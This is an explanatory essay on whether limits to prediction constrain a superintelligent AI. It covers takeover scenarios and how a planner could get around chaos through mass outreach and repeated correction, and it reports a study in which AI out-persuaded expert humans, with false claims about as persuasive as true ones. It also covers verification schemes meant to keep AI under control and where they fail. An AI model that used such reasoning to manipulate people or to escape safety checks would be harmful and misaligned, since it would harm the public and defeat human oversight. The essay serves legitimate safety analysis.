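These theorems have narrow practical reach. They show that every device has at least one thing it cannot predict, and the proof finds it by using a question about the device's own answer. A second computer could easily predict the lamp. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) makes explicit that the restrictions apply to predictions that are guaranteed to be correct. They do not limit how often a device can be right about the weather, an election or a child's grades.

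## What prediction limits imply for superintelligent AI

Wolpert's theorems and the growth of errors in chaotic systems limit every predictor, however intelligent. Some writers infer from such limits that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, would be less powerful than people often assume. Others infer that nobody can build one. How far the limits support either conclusion depends on what an AI would have to predict to reach its goals.

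### The chaos argument

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider an AI with unlimited intelligence and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue as follows:

1. Some systems that people care about are chaotic.
2. Every forecaster is slightly uncertain about a system's present state, if only because of heat and quantum effects. In a chaotic system this uncertainty grows exponentially.
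3. No intelligence can therefore predict such a system in detail for long.
4. A skill that depends on such predictions has a ceiling that more intelligence cannot raise.

AI Impacts illustrates the limits on performance with three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and chess programs play far better than people. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot more than a few bounces ahead.

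The second and third steps are well supported, but the first depends on the time scale. For example, the slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks errors in predicting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow noticeably. Chaos in the mantle therefore does not limit forecasts of volcanoes over a human lifetime. It is also hard to prove that systems with many interacting parts, such as markets, are chaotic at all.

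The argument does not rule out a superintelligence that greatly outperforms people, and Heninger and Johnson don't claim that it does. They think there is plenty of room above human ability in many tasks. Ruling it out would also require people to be close to the ceiling already in most of the skills that matter, and chaos theory doesn't support that premise. Even in weather forecasting, the standard example of chaos, learned models recently overtook the best physics-based ones. People have also landed on the Moon even though chaos affects human plans.

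### Working around chaos

AI Impacts uses the argument against a story in which an AI says something to one person, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and the chain of events ends with tiny factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because too many of its steps are unpredictable.

But a capable planner would look for a plan without those steps. Suppose it needs several thousand people to do small paid jobs, and each person it writes to has an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting. If it writes to a million people, about 10,000 will accept, with a 95 per cent chance that the number is between 9,800 and 10,200. The planner doesn't need to know which people will accept. It would still have a problem if its goal depended on one particular person's decision, or if a news report put everyone off at once.

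An agent can also steer a system that it cannot forecast. If a system's deviation from the desired path doubles at every step, an uncorrected deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten steps. A controller that measures the deviation to within 0.001 at every step and pushes back by twice the measured amount keeps it within 0.002. However, if the controller can measure and push only once every ten steps, a measurement error of 0.001 grows to about 1 before the next correction. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day. Chaos is therefore a much greater obstacle to an AI that can act only once than to one that can keep watching and intervening.

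In a contest, an AI only has to do better than its opponent. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend weather forecasts by only about three days, but an electricity trader with those three extra days of forecasts would have a large advantage over other traders. Small advantages also add up over many rounds. A player with a 52 per cent chance of winning each independent round has about an 89 per cent chance of winning the majority of 1,000 rounds, and more than a 99.99 per cent chance of winning the majority of 10,000. But if a single round decides the contest, the better player has a 48 per cent chance of losing.

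### Intelligence over long horizons

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman come closer to the stronger conclusion in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They argue that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans reach further into the future, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate strategies. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage. In their view, an AI that tried to take over the world would similarly face people equipped with AI systems that have only short-term goals, such as writing a piece of software.

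Part of their evidence is a table of the average scores of Swedish men in the army's cognitive entrance test, where the population average is 5 and the standard deviation about 2. These are some of the figures:

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
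| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Leaders make longer-term decisions than doctors or lawyers but score lower on intelligence tests. Barak and Edelman reason that if the intelligence these tests measure were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

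The table is weak evidence for this. The test's scale runs only from 1 to 9, so no group could average more than two standard deviations above the mean. Scores also rise with firm size, although larger firms are presumably harder to plan for. Medical schools select students by grades, but voters and company boards also look for other qualities. AI Impacts suggests they may accept somewhat less intelligence in return for charisma, a trade-off an AI might not face. The groups in the table also differ by less than one standard deviation, so they are a poor guide to an AI far outside the human range.

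A distant goal can also be predictable. A reader of the essay gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had outlined long before. AI Impacts agrees with Barak and Edelman that extra intelligence helps less in a chaotic system, but thinks people aided by narrow AI would be unlikely to compete successfully with a superintelligence.

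Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term planning is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6 per cent of attempts get through 100 steps, so a learner rewarded only at the end gets almost no feedback. This is a real difficulty, but value estimates and subgoals can give feedback earlier. The difficulty also affects how much training an AI needs and does not limit how well a trained one could plan.

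### Copying a skill and predicting a brain

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further, concluding in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that general AI is impossible. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, that no mathematical model can describe such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that computers can run only mathematical models. In their view, learning from data does not solve the problem, because complex systems keep changing and past data do not represent their future behaviour.

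Even the best possible copy of a particular brain may soon diverge from the original. AI Impacts estimates that where neurons behave chaotically, small differences between the two typically grow large in less than a second.

But reproducing a skill does not require predicting a brain. A chess program can beat the world champion without modelling his neurons or knowing what he will play next. Two people whose brains differ in many details can both work out that 7 times 8 is 56, and so could a copied brain that had diverged from the original. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human conversation, which is hard to reconcile with what language models now do. Their point about data is still a good reason to expect AI to fail in situations unlike its training data, as the networks trained on taxi routes did when they faced detours. But it doesn't prove that general AI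 is impossible, since people also have to learn from the past.

Heninger and Johnson are more cautious about the brain, arguing that chaos makes it much harder, and perhaps impossible, to emulate one on an ordinary computer. Anyone who believed in general AI mainly because brain emulation seemed feasible should be less confident. They also find it plausible that some human abilities depend on chaos amplifying atomic-scale uncertainty, but do not name one. If such an ability only required unpredictable behaviour, a program could use a random number generator instead.

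### Manipulating unpredictable people

Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos makes people harder to manipulate. An AI might want to simulate a person, test many messages on the simulation and send the most effective one, but it cannot do this if accurate simulation is impossible. Barak and Edelman are sceptical about manipulation for another reason, pointing out that an adult's greater intelligence is of limited help in persuading a child to give up a toy.

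In a series of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

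| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was above 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

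Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

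In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

These results show that an AI can persuade unpredictable people without simulating them. In the political experiments, every model followed the same general instruction to persuade by providing information, although it could respond to what each person wrote. Only the average effect had to be predictable, as with the planner who writes to a million people.

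But the study did not test the precise, long-term control that Heninger and Johnson had in mind. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, so the results may not carry over to friends, spoken conversation or decisions with higher stakes. Repeated conversations would give an AI the kind of feedback that makes it possible to steer unpredictable systems, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether they would maintain or increase the effect.

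The study is also only weak evidence that AI understands people better than experts do, because the AI did no better than the coached debaters at the same speed and length. But in practice, nobody has to limit an AI to human speed.

### Proving that an AI is safe

Limits on prediction also affect attempts to make AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes checking an AI's actions with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

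The world model needs only enough detail to express the specification. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens requires a model of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences, but no model of the economy. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model, because the same advice can help one person and harm another. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on the state of human cells.

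A learned model that predicts accurately may still be unsuitable for judging safety. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. An engineer also has to know how the risk would change if visibility or a sensor got worse, and under what conditions the safety claim stops being valid. Learned models usually do not represent those conditions explicitly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or later updates.

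An obvious objection is that nobody can specify the real world well enough for such proofs, partly because of chaos. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, an AI that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, this guarantees only 37 per cent. Guaranteeing 99 per cent requires an ε of about 0.00001. That ε must also hold for the actions the AI chooses, and planners tend to exploit a model's errors.

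They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This does not follow, because a dangerous plan may rely on feedback and avoid unpredictable steps. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do.

Finally, they reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so does not make a strong guarantee possible.

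### Conservative bounds and restricted domains

A more practical answer is to prove safety without predicting exactly what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe under every behaviour in the set.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 6 metres from a car's lane and can run at no more than 3 metres per second, so she needs at least two seconds to reach it. If the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second, it can stop within two seconds from any speed up to 9 metres per second, or about 32 kilometres per hour. As long as the car stays below that speed, and slows further if she comes closer, it will be stationary by the time she reaches the lane, whatever she decides to do.

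A pedestrian only 1.5 metres from the lane can reach it in half a second, so the only speed this method can prove safe is zero, although drivers pass people on pavements all the time. A less cautious model would have to assume something about how pedestrians behave, and the guarantee would depend on that assumption.

Another option is to restrict where the AI operates. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a self-driving car should monitor whether the assumptions of its world model still hold. When those assumptions fail, for example in unexpected weather, a backup system would take over with a smaller set of safety rules. This works only if the car detects the problem in time and has a safe response available.

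### Verification work in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on this approach, according to the web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

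The programme has since become narrower in some ways. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped a planned machine-learning project because he expected general AI models to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for modelling and verification. In the revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), the new director, Nora Ammann, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and makes cybersecurity the initial focus. ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical systems, though existing projects can finish. For one of these, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals to help model the industry.

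Cybersecurity suits verification better than most fields, because a program's rules are known exactly and a proof can cover every possible input. Dalrymple's leading test case was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids. Barak and Edelman had also suggested that AI with short-term goals could help people verify far more software.

Even here, a proof's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its latest call for proposals was for teams to build verified components and teams to attack them.

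Extending such guarantees to learned world models is still mostly a proposal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent should build a symbolic summary that a verifier can reason about, alongside its predictive model. It cites early work in which researchers could measure the error this simplification introduces. That measurement would also have to remain valid in situations the agent had not yet encountered for a guarantee to hold in the real world.
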